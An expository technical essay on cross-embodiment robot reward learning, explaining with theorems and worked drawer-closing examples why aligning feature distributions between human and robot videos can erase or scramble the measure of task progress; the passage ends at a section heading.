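# Why matching feature distributions across robot bodies and cameras does not guarantee a shared measure of task progress

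## Learning a reward from one body and using it on another

Cross-embodiment reward learning trains a robot with a reward learned from videos of a different body, usually a human one. A robot that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) needs a reward, a number that is higher when the task is going better, and writing one by hand for every task is hard. Demonstrations on the robot itself are expensive because each requires a physical machine, an operator and a fresh set-up of the scene. Videos of people handling objects are plentiful, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that hands and grippers differ in shape and possible movements, that cameras on people and robots see from different places, and that human video contains no robot commands.

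In a simple case, a camera above a desk films a human hand pushing a drawer shut. The learner is a two-finger gripper on a robot arm, filmed by a camera off to one side. Nobody has matched the gripper's frames to frames of the hand video. Copying the hand's movements won't work either, because even two robots of the same build cannot match each other move for move if one has a lower speed limit, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning from Observation*. A judgement of whether the drawer is open, half shut or shut might carry over. If a program can learn that judgement from the hand videos and apply it to the gripper's camera, the robot can practise until the drawer closes.

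The embodiment is the body that performs the task. Observations of one embodiment from one camera make up a domain. Here the source domain is the hand seen from above, and the target domain is the gripper seen from the side.

### From frames to a reward

The first component is an encoder, a learned function that turns an image into a vector. The numbers in that vector are the features. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, train an encoder φ on videos of several different bodies, all of which complete the task, and then freeze it. They average the features of the last frame of every video, which gives a point g that stands for "finished". The reward for a new state s is the negative squared distance to that point, divided by a scale κ:

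r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

As the gripper's frames move towards g in feature space, the reward rises towards zero. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the gripper's behaviour to maximise this reward. XIRL trains its encoder on the order of events in the videos, without matching feature distributions, but the later steps would be the same with any encoder.

Other systems replace the distance with a progress predictor. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) takes an instruction, a starting image and a short sequence of recent frames, and predicts progress as a number from 0 to 1. The number can stop rising, or fall if the robot undoes its work. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) uses the change in predicted progress after each action as the reward. If the robot pushes the drawer and progress rises from 0.5 to 0.6,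 the reward is 0.1. If it then lets the drawer slide back and progress returns to 0.5, the reward is -0.1.

In either design, the robot learns what the task is from the features alone. This is risky, as Zakka and colleagues acknowledge, because their demonstrations contain only successes, but the encoder must also produce sensible features for failures, which take up much of a learner's time. If the reward happens to rise whenever the gripper hides the drawer front from the camera, the algorithm will train the robot to hide the drawer front.

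### What progress measures

Published methods use the word "progress" for several quantities. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, find that systems with similar descriptions often solve different problems. For the drawer, we should distinguish how much of the intended change to the drawer is complete, how much of the video has elapsed, and how much effort this body still needs to finish the task.

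Some invented timings show how the three quantities can differ. The hand takes one second to reach the drawer and one second to push it shut at a steady speed. The gripper takes four seconds to line up and one second to push the drawer half shut, when the arm runs out of reach. It then spends four seconds repositioning and one more second pushing. When each drawer is first half shut, the quantities are as follows.

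| Body | Share of object change | Share of video elapsed | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 seconds |
| Gripper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 seconds |

The drawer is the only thing the two bodies have in common. While the gripper repositions, the elapsed fraction of the gripper's video rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but the drawer does not move.

Elapsed time is popular because it needs no manual labeling; later frames of a successful video count as closer to the end. Zhang and colleagues note that this assumes progress correlates sufficiently with time, and that waiting, searching or careful alignment can produce long plateaus. Remaining effort is useful to a controller, and some methods learn a value or a distance to the goal that approximates it. But it depends on the body, so a gripper that needs five more seconds and a hand that needs half a second *should* get different numbers.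 The object change is the only one of these measures that both bodies could share, even in principle. Without further qualification, "task progress" here means how far the task has been completed in a state, as a number from 0 to 1 or as a yes/no label. XIRL scores agents this way in its simulated sweeping task, using the fraction of debris that ends up in the target zone.

Even when progress means the same thing for two bodies, they can differ in how often they visit each level of it. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A hand is likely to scoop up all five at once, whereas a two-finger gripper may have to move them one at a time, passing through one fifth, two fifths and so on. In the drawer timings, the gripper spends 40 per cent of its video at exactly one half, which the hand crosses in an instant. A domain's progress distribution is how often each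 level occurs in its data.

### Why raw features fail, and how alignment is meant to help

Ordinary training does not prevent an encoder from recording which body is in view. The largest difference between its features for the two sets of drawer videos may well come from skin versus metal, or from the angle of the desk. If the point g comes only from hand videos, the distance from a gripper frame to g can then mostly reflect the absence of a hand and hardly change as the drawer closes.

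*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) brought domain confusion to imitation across viewpoints. It describes the same problem with rewards that come from a discriminator, a classifier that separates expert behaviour from the learner's. When the expert and learner act in different surroundings, the discriminator quickly learns to tell them apart by those surroundings, so the gripper would score badly however well it closed the drawer.

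The usual remedy is marginal alignment, which trains the encoder until the features have the same overall distribution in both domains. Wilson and Cook (2018), in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, explain that a predictor that works on source features may then also work on target features, because they resemble those it trained on. They add that the approach assumes that such features exist and that the proportions of the labels do not differ much between domains. For the drawer, the second assumption requires the hand videos and the gripper videos to show open, half-shut and shut drawers in about the same proportions, but the timings above show that they do not.

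Domain confusion carries out marginal alignment by adversarial training. The standard recipe comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, and for the drawer it would run like this:

1. Draw a batch of hand frames with progress labels and a batch of gripper frames without any, and pass both through the encoder.
2. Give the hand features to a progress predictor and compute its error, the task loss L_y.
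3. Give all the features to a domain classifier, which guesses "hand" or "gripper" for each, and compute its error, the domain loss L_d.
4. Update the progress predictor to lower L_y and the domain classifier to lower L_d.
5. Update the encoder to lower L_y and to *raise* L_d.

Step 5 is the unusual one. With θ for the encoder's parameters, μ for the learning rate and w for the alignment weight, the update is

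θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − w · ∂L_d/∂θ)

If the minus sign inside the bracket were a plus, training would push the two sets of features apart, because that makes the domain classifier's job easier. Ganin and colleagues obtain the minus sign with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so standard training software can handle the rest. (In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier account of the layer, the multiplier includes the alignment weight.) Setting w to zero switches alignment off for the encoder. With a large w, the encoder may give up accuracy on the hand videos to produce features that the domain classifier cannot tell apart.

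The procedure never measures how far the gripper has closed the drawer. The domain classifier is given features and a domain label, and its accuracy can fall to chance whether or not the features of half-shut drawers in one domain match those of half-shut drawers in the other.

The method can work very well. Ganin and colleagues generated a source domain of two interlocking crescents, one per class, with 150 points each. For the target domain, they drew new crescents the same way, rotated them by 35 degrees and removed the labels. An ordinary small network classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points, while the same network trained with domain confusion classified every point in both domains correctly. The test was an easy one, though, because the classes are equally common in the two domains by construction and a modest rotation leaves most points of a class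 near their counterparts.

Some methods measure the distance between the two sets of features without a domain classifier. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average values that smooth functions take on the two sets, and with a suitable family of functions it is zero only if the distributions are equal. Optimal transport computes the least total movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. Like domain confusion, the basic versions of both methods compare overall distributions without using any measure of task progress.

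### The error bound behind alignment

Ganin and colleagues derived their method from a theorem about transfer between domains, of which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the fullest version. It concerns yes/no labels, so let the question be whether the drawer is shut. A domain in their sense is a distribution D over inputs together with a function that gives the correct label for each input. Let h be a predictor from some class H, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be its error rates on the source and the target. Then, apart from a term for sampling error that shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate,

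ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus half a distance between the domains, plus the best achievable joint error. To find the distance d, take any two predictors in H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs; d is twice the largest gap over all such pairs. The last term is

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

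which is the joint error of the single predictor that does best on both domains together.

The proof shows why the bound must include λ. If h* is that best joint predictor, the error rate of h on gripper frames is at most the error rate of h* there plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on gripper frames exceeds their disagreement rate on hand frames by at most ½ d. On hand frames, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Together, these steps bound the error rate of h on gripper frames by its error rate on hand frames, plus ½ d, plus the error rates of h* on both sets of frames, which sum to λ.

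If the source error is 2 per cent, the distance term is 3 per cent and λ is 1 per cent, the upper bound on the error for the gripper is 6 per cent. If λ is 50 per cent instead, the bound rises to 55 per cent, which is higher than the error rate expected from tossing a coin.

The domain classifier is used to estimate the distance in the second term. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to separate source from target and measuring its error. In the approximation that Ganin and colleagues use, an error rate of e gives a distance of 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For the guarantee to hold, they require the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label predictor, since a very crude classifier would give a distance of zero between domains that differ a great deal.

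The theorem applies less directly to a robot than to a fixed set of photographs. Progress is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, which requires a version of the bound for a different loss. The bound also assumes a fixed target distribution, but as a gripper learns, the frames its camera records shift toward those with higher reward.

The larger difficulty concerns λ, the bound's third term. Once an encoder is in place, the bound applies to features, and Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, observe that alignment methods in effect minimise the first two terms. Training on progress labels for the hand lowers the source error, and domain confusion lowers the distance. Neither step acts directly on λ. Neither can measure it, because computing λ requires progress labels for the gripper, which the method is meant to do without.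 Ben-David and colleagues say that when λ is large no predictor does well on both domains, and they regard small λ as the case that matters for adaptation.

A person can tell from either raw drawer video whether the drawer is shut, so one rule works for both and λ is plausibly small. For a trained encoder, the λ in the bound depends on which images the encoder maps to the same features. Alignment methods assume that this λ stays small while training reduces the other two terms, but that assumption can fail. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which λ is 0 for the raw inputs and 1 after a perfectly aligning encoder. They also prove a lower bound on joint error for domains whose label proportions differ.

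## Proof that alignment forces errors when progress distributions differ

Suppose the drawer is shut in 50 per cent of the hand frames but only 10 per cent of the gripper frames. A perfect predictor would label exactly those shares "done". After perfect marginal alignment, however, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so any predictor that uses only those features must label the same share of frames "done" in both, and it must therefore make errors in at least one. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) makes the point more generally. If the label distributions differ, even the true labeling function violates marginal alignment, because its outputs have the same distribution as the labels.

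Zhao and colleagues express this conflict as a lower bound on joint error.

### The theorem and its proof

The bound uses the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions P and Q. Let M be their average, (P + Q)/2, and let KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from M. Then

d_JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

The quantity under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides whether we draw a hand frame or a gripper frame, the divergence between the two feature distributions is the average number of bits of information that the frame's features provide about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The proof needs the square root because it satisfies the triangle inequality, while the divergence itself does not.

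Write Y_S and Y_T for the distributions of true labels in the source and target, and Z_S and Z_T for the distributions of features. If the labels are at least as far apart as the features, then for every predictor h that uses those features

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ ( d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) )²

Better alignment reduces the subtracted distance and so raises the minimum joint error. Training the encoder does not change the distance between the labels, which depends only on the videos.

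For the proof, let Ŷ_S and Ŷ_T be the distributions of the predictor's answers.

1. The predictor computes its answers from the features, so an answer cannot reveal more about the coin than the features do. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T).
2. By the triangle inequality, the distance from Y_S to Y_T is at most the length of the detour through the answers: d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d_JS(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
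3. Within one domain, the share of "done" answers can differ from the true share of "done" frames by at most the error rate, since each wrong answer shifts the count by one frame. For yes/no labels the Jensen-Shannon divergence is never larger than the difference in shares. So d_JS(Y_S, Ŷ_S) ≤ √ε_S, and likewise for the target.
4. Together these give d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T. The two roots add up to at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)). Moving the feature distance to the other side and squaring yields the theorem.

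The proof makes no assumptions about the encoder's training method, size or amount of training data. The bound applies to domain confusion, maximum mean discrepancy and optimal transport to the extent that they match the features.

Zhao and colleagues show in a corollary that the same inequality holds even if each body has its own encoder, with one network for hand images and another for gripper images. Step 1 concerns only how features are mapped to answers, so it does not matter how many networks produced the features. Separate *predictors* would break the proof, because the same feature vector could then mean "done" for the hand and "not done" for the gripper. But a gripper predictor needs gripper progress labels, which alignment was supposed to make unnecessary.

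Zhao and colleagues prove the theorem for yes/no labels that the image fully determines. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes and to noisy labels, so it also applies to progress divided into ten levels, or to frames in which the gripper partly hides the drawer. Their version also covers methods that feed the predictor's outputs to the domain classifier along with the features.

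### A stronger bound for done and not done

For yes/no progress there is a simpler bound, and it is much stronger. Let p_S and p_T be the true shares of "done" frames and q_S and q_T the shares on which the predictor answers "done". Then

|p_S − p_T| ≤ |p_S − q_S| + |q_S − q_T| + |q_T − p_T| ≤ ε_S + d_TV(Z_S, Z_T) + ε_T

Here d_TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Predicting "done" from the features is such an event, so |q_S − q_T| cannot exceed d_TV. The gap between the two true shares of "done" frames is therefore at most the joint error plus the total-variation distance between the features. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for classifiers that must predict "yes" equally often for two groups of people, where the groups correspond to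 the domains here.

If 50 per cent of hand frames and 10 per cent of gripper frames are labelled done, perfect alignment forces a joint error of at least 0.40, the gap between the two shares. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is about 0.147, and the original theorem guarantees a joint error of only half that, about 0.073. Under perfect alignment, the total-variation bound is always at least twice as strong, because the divergence never exceeds the gap in shares and the original theorem halves the divergence.

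No bound that depends only on the shares can improve on 0.40, because a predictor can attain it. Such a predictor is right on every hand frame, and it answers "done" on all the gripper frames that show a shut drawer and on another 40 per cent of the gripper frames. All of the 0.40 error is then on the gripper video, where the predictor answers "done" on half the frames and at most a fifth of those show a shut drawer. Since training minimises the source error, this is roughly the best outcome to expect.

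In practice alignment is never exact. A domain classifier that still errs 45 per cent of the time, on equal numbers of hand and gripper frames, shows that the total-variation distance is at least 0.10. A better classifier might find a larger distance, so the distance could be well above 0.10 and the true bound well below 0.30. It is safer to use the gap between the predicted shares, as Zhao and Gordon do in a corollary:

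ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T| − |q_S − q_T|

The predictor's output gives q_S and q_T directly. If it classifies 50 per cent of hand frames and 45 per cent of gripper frames as done, and a person checks a sample of gripper frames and finds that about 10 per cent are done, the joint error is at least about 0.35. Labelling that sample takes much less work than labelling a training set.

Zhao and Gordon compared the theory with a network that predicts from US census records whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The true shares were 31.0 per cent for men and 11.3 per cent for women, a gap of 0.197. They trained the network against a classifier that guessed sex from its features, and raised the weight of that adversarial loss in steps. Going from no adversary to the highest weight reduced the gap in predicted shares from 0.189 to 0.028 and raised the joint error from 0.275 to 0.360. The theory's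 minimum joint error at the highest weight is 0.169, about half the measured value. Much of the measured error did not come from alignment, since it was already 0.275 without the adversary. The network also had income labels for both groups during training. A gripper without progress labels is in a worse position, because training does not minimize the error on its data.

### Progress on a scale from 0 to 1

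Most progress predictors output a number rather than a yes or no. The corresponding bound uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁. For two distributions on a line, sort the values of each, pair them by rank and average the differences. With F⁻¹(t) for the progress level that a share t of a domain's frames do not exceed,

W₁(Y_S, Y_T) = ∫₀¹ | F_S⁻¹(t) − F_T⁻¹(t) | dt

The proof again makes a detour through the predictions. Within one domain, the frames themselves provide a pairing of true and predicted progress, and the average difference under that pairing is the mean absolute error (MAE). W₁ is the smallest average difference that any pairing can achieve, so it is no larger than the MAE. Hence

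W₁(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ MAE_S + W₁(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + MAE_T

and under perfect alignment the middle term is zero. The published form is due to Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, who proves it for a whole family of error measures, again with groups of people in place of domains. A corollary replaces W₁ with the difference between the two averages, which is easier to compute but can be smaller.

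Suppose progress is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the hand videos and from 0 to 0.2 in the gripper videos. At rank t, the hand is at t and the gripper is at 0.2t, so they differ by 0.8t, which averages 0.4. The two mean absolute errors must therefore add up to at least 0.4. An encoder attains this minimum if it gives a gripper frame at progress y the same features as a hand frame at progress 5y. A predictor on those features can be exactly right about the hand, but it then overstates the gripper's progress by 4y, which averages 0.4.

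The problem remains even when every video shows success. In the drawer timings given earlier, both bodies shut the drawer completely, but the hand spends half its video at zero progress, while the gripper spends 40 per cent at zero and another 40 per cent at one half. Average progress is 0.25 for the hand and 0.30 for the gripper, so the corollary gives a minimum error of only 0.05. The Wasserstein distance is 0.125 because it also counts the differences caused by the gripper's long pause at one half, most of which cancel out in the averages.

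When alignment is imperfect, the middle term stays in the inequality. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, this term is at most the total-variation distance between the feature distributions. Methods based on optimal transport measure a Wasserstein distance instead, and Zhao shows that the middle term is at most that distance times the predictor's steepness, meaning the most its output can change per unit of movement in feature space. An encoder can cut the measured distance a hundredfold by dividing every feature by 100, and a predictor a hundred times steeper will then give the same answers as before. A small transport loss is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless training also limits the predictor's steepness.

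Other papers reach similar conclusions by different arguments. *On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (2021) concludes that, for classification with separate source and target encoders, matching the features harms the target classifier when label shift is large and the source loss is small. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) bounds squared error in terms of the squared Wasserstein distance. Its predictor can take the group as an input, so providing the domain does not help if the outputs must still have the same distribution in both domains. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) characterises exactly which combinations of accuracy and invariance are achievable in regression.

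Alignment can also add negligible error. On law-school data, Zhao added a Wasserstein penalty and raised its weight until the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative prediction curves fell from 0.296 to 0.048. The summed error of the two groups was 0.069 without the penalty and stayed between 0.059 and 0.069 with it. The theorem allows this when the true outcomes of the two groups lie close together on the scale. Whether this holds for robot data depends on how people collect them.

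### Why reward learning invites unequal progress

Successful demonstrations end at the goal, and many of their frames may show the task done or nearly done. An untrained robot rarely reaches the goal. If engineers align its frames with the demonstrations at this stage, they align two data sets that differ in task progress, which the reward is supposed to measure.

The mismatch also changes during training. Suppose the hand's share of "done" frames stays at 50 per cent while the gripper improves, and the engineers realign the encoder perfectly at every stage.

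| Gripper's behaviour | Share of its frames "done" | Minimum joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never shuts the drawer | 0% | 0.50 |
| Shuts it occasionally | 10% | 0.40 |
| Done as often as the hand | 50% | 0 |
| Shuts it at once and waits | 90% | 0.40 |

In the last row, the gripper outperforms the hand it learned from. If the predictor labels the hand's frames correctly, it labels only half of the gripper's frames "done", so at least 40 per cent of all the gripper's frames show a shut drawer but are not labelled "done".

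Under perfect alignment, any reward that depends only on the features, such as the negative squared distance to a goal point, also has the same average over the gripper's frames as over the hand's. If the engineers repeatedly realign the features, the gripper's average reward stays at the hand's average however well the gripper performs, so a rising reward curve could reflect only incomplete alignment. If they instead align once and freeze the encoder, the theorem applies to the frames they used for alignment and guarantees nothing about frames from a later policy.

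Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, want features that encode only how complete the task is and ignore differences between the expert's domain and the agent's. These aims conflict when the expert finishes and the agent does not, because completion alone then reveals which of the two is in view. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, also extract domain-invariant features from single frames, then label expert frames by time step and use the labels to assign rewards. The labels add information about order that alignment lacks. The lower bound would still apply to the features if they were matched between frames from an expert that finishes and frames from a learner that does not.

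The minimum error falls to zero if both data sets have the same progress distribution, for instance because people filmed each body at the same set of drawer positions. Balancing the data this way requires knowing the progress of the gripper's frames. Reweighting the source frames is an alternative, but it requires an estimate of the gripper's progress distribution.

### When errors leave the order of states intact

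A robot can learn from a reward that is wrong about every state, as long as the reward ranks behaviours correctly. The theorems above bound only prediction error, not errors in that ranking. In the continuous example, the encoder that turns y into 5y makes a drawer that is one tenth shut score as half shut, but a drawer that is more shut always scores higher. Multiplying every reward by 5 does not change which policy is best. If the reward also includes a penalty for time or energy, progress counts five times as much as intended relative to that penalty, which could make the gripper move too hastily but not in the wrong direction.

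The multiplication by 5 comes from the shapes of the two distributions. An encoder that aligns perfectly and keeps the order of states must match them by rank. A gripper frame that is further along than 70 per cent of the gripper's frames gets the features of a hand frame that is further along than 70 per cent of the hand's, so the reward depends on the frame's rank among gripper frames. If both distributions are uniform, predicted progress is a linear function of the gripper's true progress y. If the hand instead starts slowly and speeds up, so that its progress at rank t is t², and the gripper is still spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, a gripper frame at progress y has rank 5y and its predicted progress is 25y².

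This curve keeps the states in order but can still give the worse policy a higher reward. A cautious policy that always leaves the drawer at 0.10 has a true average of 0.10, while a rough one that reaches 0.20 in two attempts out of five and otherwise fails to move the drawer averages 0.08. If the reward is predicted progress at the end of the attempt, the cautious policy averages 0.25 and the rough one 0.40, so the robot will learn to be rough. Keeping states in order is enough when the robot can reliably reach whichever state it aims for, but when outcomes are uncertain, the spacing between states matters too.

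The straight-line encoder also gives a misleading reward once the gripper passes 0.2, the furthest point in the data used for alignment. The predictor already outputs 1 at that point. If its output cannot go higher, a drawer one fifth shut and a drawer fully shut get the same reward, so there is no incentive to keep pushing. A reward based on distance to a goal point can be worse. Suppose the feature is a single number, equal to y for the hand and 5y for the gripper, and this relation continues beyond 0.2. With a goal point of 1, the gripper's reward is −(5y − 1)²/κ, which peaks at y = 0.2. At y = 0.4 the reward is back to its value for an untouched drawer, and for a fully shut drawer it is sixteen times as negative. A policy trained on this reward would learn to push the drawer a fifth of the way and hold it there.

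Realigning the encoder as the robot explores might fix this. If exploration has spread the gripper's frames evenly from 0 to 0.4, a newly aligned encoder that preserves their order will map y to 2.5y, so the reward again increases past 0.2. The drawer position that used to earn 1 now earns 0.5, which is a problem for any algorithm that stores old rewards, but at every stage the reward still increases with progress. A robot could therefore in principle learn the whole task from a reward whose joint error is large for most of training. I would not count on it, because the encoder must preserve the order of the frames, and marginal alignment does not require that.

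An encoder that turns y into 1 − 5y aligns the features just as well. The gripper's values again spread evenly from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can tell them from the hand's. The predictor is still exactly right for the hand. Its mean absolute error on the gripper is about 0.43, hardly more than the minimum of 0.40, but an untouched drawer now gets the highest reward. Prediction error is therefore nearly the same for a reward that would train the gripper to start closing the drawer and one that would train it to leave the drawer alone.

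The bounds are also uninformative when the progress distributions match. If progress is uniform from 0 to 1 for both bodies, every lower bound in this section is zero under perfect alignment. An encoder can still map the gripper's progress y to 1 − y. This aligns the features perfectly and leaves the error on the hand at zero, but gives the gripper a mean absolute error of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem has the same limit. In the example they construct, the two domains have equal label distributions, so the theorem guarantees only that the joint error is at least 0.

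## Constructed examples of erased progress and mismatched states

A perfectly aligned encoder can produce a useless reward for two reasons. It may have discarded information about progress, or it may have kept that information but given the same features to the wrong pairs of states. A few small examples isolate each failure by ruling out noise, limited data and unfinished training as causes.

### Erased progress

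The simplest encoder that aligns two domains maps every image to the same vector. Zhao and colleagues point out that any distance between the two feature distributions is then zero, whatever the domains are. But an open drawer and a shut one then have the same features, so every predictor must give the same output for both. If the drawer is shut in half of a domain's frames, the predictor is wrong on half of that domain's frames.

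If the hand videos have progress labels, the task loss would penalise this encoder, because its error on those videos is just as large. Adversarial imitation has no such labels. Its discriminator is trained only to distinguish expert frames from learner frames, and in the basic set-up all the expert frames come from the hand and all the learner frames come from the gripper.

Let b record which body is in the frame and e record whether the frame comes from an expert. The mutual information between the features Z and the body is

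I(Z; b) = H(b) − H(b | Z)

where H(b) is the uncertainty about the body in bits, and H(b | Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the features. With equal numbers of hand and gripper frames, H(b) is 1 bit. Perfect alignment means that I(Z; b) = 0. But b and e are the same variable here, since every hand frame is expert and no gripper frame is, so I(Z; e) = 0 too.

The reward follows directly. Cetin and Celiktutan use

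r = log p − log(1 − p)

where p is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the features came from the expert. If the features carry no information about that, the best estimate is ½ for every frame and the reward is always 0. The gripper earns the same for shutting the drawer, opening it or staying still. Adversarial imitation also ends with a flat reward when it succeeds, because the learner then behaves like the expert. Perfect alignment makes the reward flat at the start, before the gripper has learned anything.

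The argument applies only to the discriminator's input. Cetin and Celiktutan's discriminator receives the features of four successive frames, while the network that estimates domain information receives one frame at a time. A hand closing a drawer and a gripper opening one can produce the same single-frame features in opposite orders, and a discriminator could still use the order to separate the sequences. Aligning whole sequences would remove that difference in order.

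It also helps to film the hand failing at the task, as Stadie and colleagues did in their third-person method. Body and expertise then no longer match in every frame, but they remain correlated as long as the gripper contributes no expert frames, and the lower bound for unequal label shares still applies.

### A task with two binary variables

Cetin and Celiktutan describe a toy task in which an agent must reach a target state and stay there. Each observation has two binary variables. The first, x, is 1 in the expert's domain and 0 in the agent's. The second, y, is 1 in the target state and 0 elsewhere. A good encoder would therefore keep y and drop x. The data are four trajectories of three frames from each domain.

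| | Frames in the target state | Frames elsewhere | Share in the target state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Agent | 2 | 10 | 1/6 |

The expert accounts for 8 of the 10 frames in the target state, so a frame with y = 1 comes from the expert with probability 4/5. For y = 0, the probability is 4/14, or 2/7. Without knowing y, it is 1/2. Progress therefore provides about 0.20 bits of information about the domain, so an encoder that outputs y and ignores x violates the requirement of zero information.

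Cetin and Celiktutan conclude that a deterministic encoder must discard y. Their conclusion holds for these counts, but their proof assumes that features independent of the domain cannot depend on x, which isn't true in general. Counting frames avoids that assumption. A deterministic encoder sorts frames into groups with identical features, and exact alignment requires each group to hold the same share of each domain's frames. A group can hold a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 of the expert's frames, and 0, 1/6, 5/6 or 1 of the agent's. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists, so exact alignment requires a constant encoder, which gives all 24 frames the same features.

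Now suppose the agent improves and spends 4 of its 12 frames in the target state. Its shares are then 1/3 inside and 2/3 outside, the reverse of the expert's. The encoder can now align the domains by giving the expert's frames *in* the target state the same features as the agent's frames *outside* it. A predictor trained on the expert's progress would then rate the agent's failures as successes. The proof does not account for such an encoder, which depends on x and still produces features that are independent of the domain.

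A randomised encoder can keep some information about progress even with the original counts. It could output 1 for every frame in the target state, 0 for the expert's other frames, and 1 with probability 3/5 for the agent's other frames. It would then output 1 for two thirds of the frames in each domain. It would be correct for every expert frame and wrong for half of the agent's, which is the smallest joint error possible given the domains' different shares of target-state frames. A discriminator that compares expert with agent would still give the same reward for every frame, because the encoder's outputs have the same distribution in both domains.

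Real systems rarely reach this extreme. Cetin and Celiktutan note that Stadie and colleagues penalise domain information with a fixed weight rather than forcing it to zero, so some of it remains, along with some information about expertise. Cetin and Celiktutan designed their own algorithm to let the features of expert and learner frames carry up to 1 bit of domain information.

### Mismatched states with equal label shares

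The erasure in the toy task happened because the bodies succeeded at different rates. Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example without that difference. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), and the correct label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), and the correct label is 1 *below* 3/2, so half of each domain has label 1. A predictor that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right about every input in both domains.

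The encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, so both domains become uniform on (0, 1) and their distributions match. But the correct label is now 1 for encoded source inputs above ½ and encoded target inputs below ½, and 0 otherwise. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so a predictor's error rates on the two domains add up to 1. A predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target input.

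The upper bound of Ben-David and colleagues holds throughout. The predictors considered here output 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. Before alignment, two of them can disagree on every source input and no target input, so the distance term has its largest possible value. For a predictor with no source error, the terms are as follows.

| | Source error | Half the distance | λ | Upper bound on target error |
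|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Before alignment, the whole bound came from the distance. An engineer would see alignment reduce that distance from its maximum to zero, but the whole bound now comes from λ, which nobody can measure without target labels.

### The reversed drawer

The same example applies to closing a drawer. Let y be the drawer's progress toward being shut, uniform from 0 to 1 for both bodies, and let the label be 1 when the drawer is more than half shut. If the raw input is y − 1 for the hand and 2 − y for the gripper, Zhao and colleagues' encoder turns them into y and 1 − y, respectively.

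This could happen with ordinary cameras. If the two cameras are on opposite sides of the desk, the drawer front may move to the right in the hand's video and to the left in the gripper's. An encoder that outputs the horizontal position of the drawer front, scaled to run from 0 to 1, then gives y for the hand and 1 − y for the gripper. The two distributions match even before the encoder is trained to align them.

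A progress predictor trained on the hand learns to output the feature unchanged. If the reward is the change in predicted progress, the gripper receives a reward of −0.1 when it pushes the drawer from 0.5 to 0.6, and +0.1 when it pulls the drawer back. A reward based on distance to the hand's goal point, which is 1 here, is also wrong for the gripper. It equals −y²/κ, which is highest when the drawer is fully open. Neither training loss shows the problem, and the gripper's reward rises as it learns to open the drawer.

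Many other rearrangements align equally well. The encoder could swap the two halves of the gripper's range, adding ½ to progress below one half and subtracting ½ from the rest. The reward would then rise until the drawer was almost half shut and drop to its minimum at the halfway point. Cutting the range into ten equal pieces gives 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which leave the features uniform, though only one is correct.

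If the features have several dimensions, the encoder can also swap progress with another variable. Suppose each body's sideways position is uniform from 0 to 1 and independent of progress. An encoder could output (progress, position) for the hand and (position, progress) for the gripper, and the two feature distributions would match exactly. A predictor that uses the first number as its measure of progress would then reward the gripper for moving sideways.

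### What additional constraints exclude
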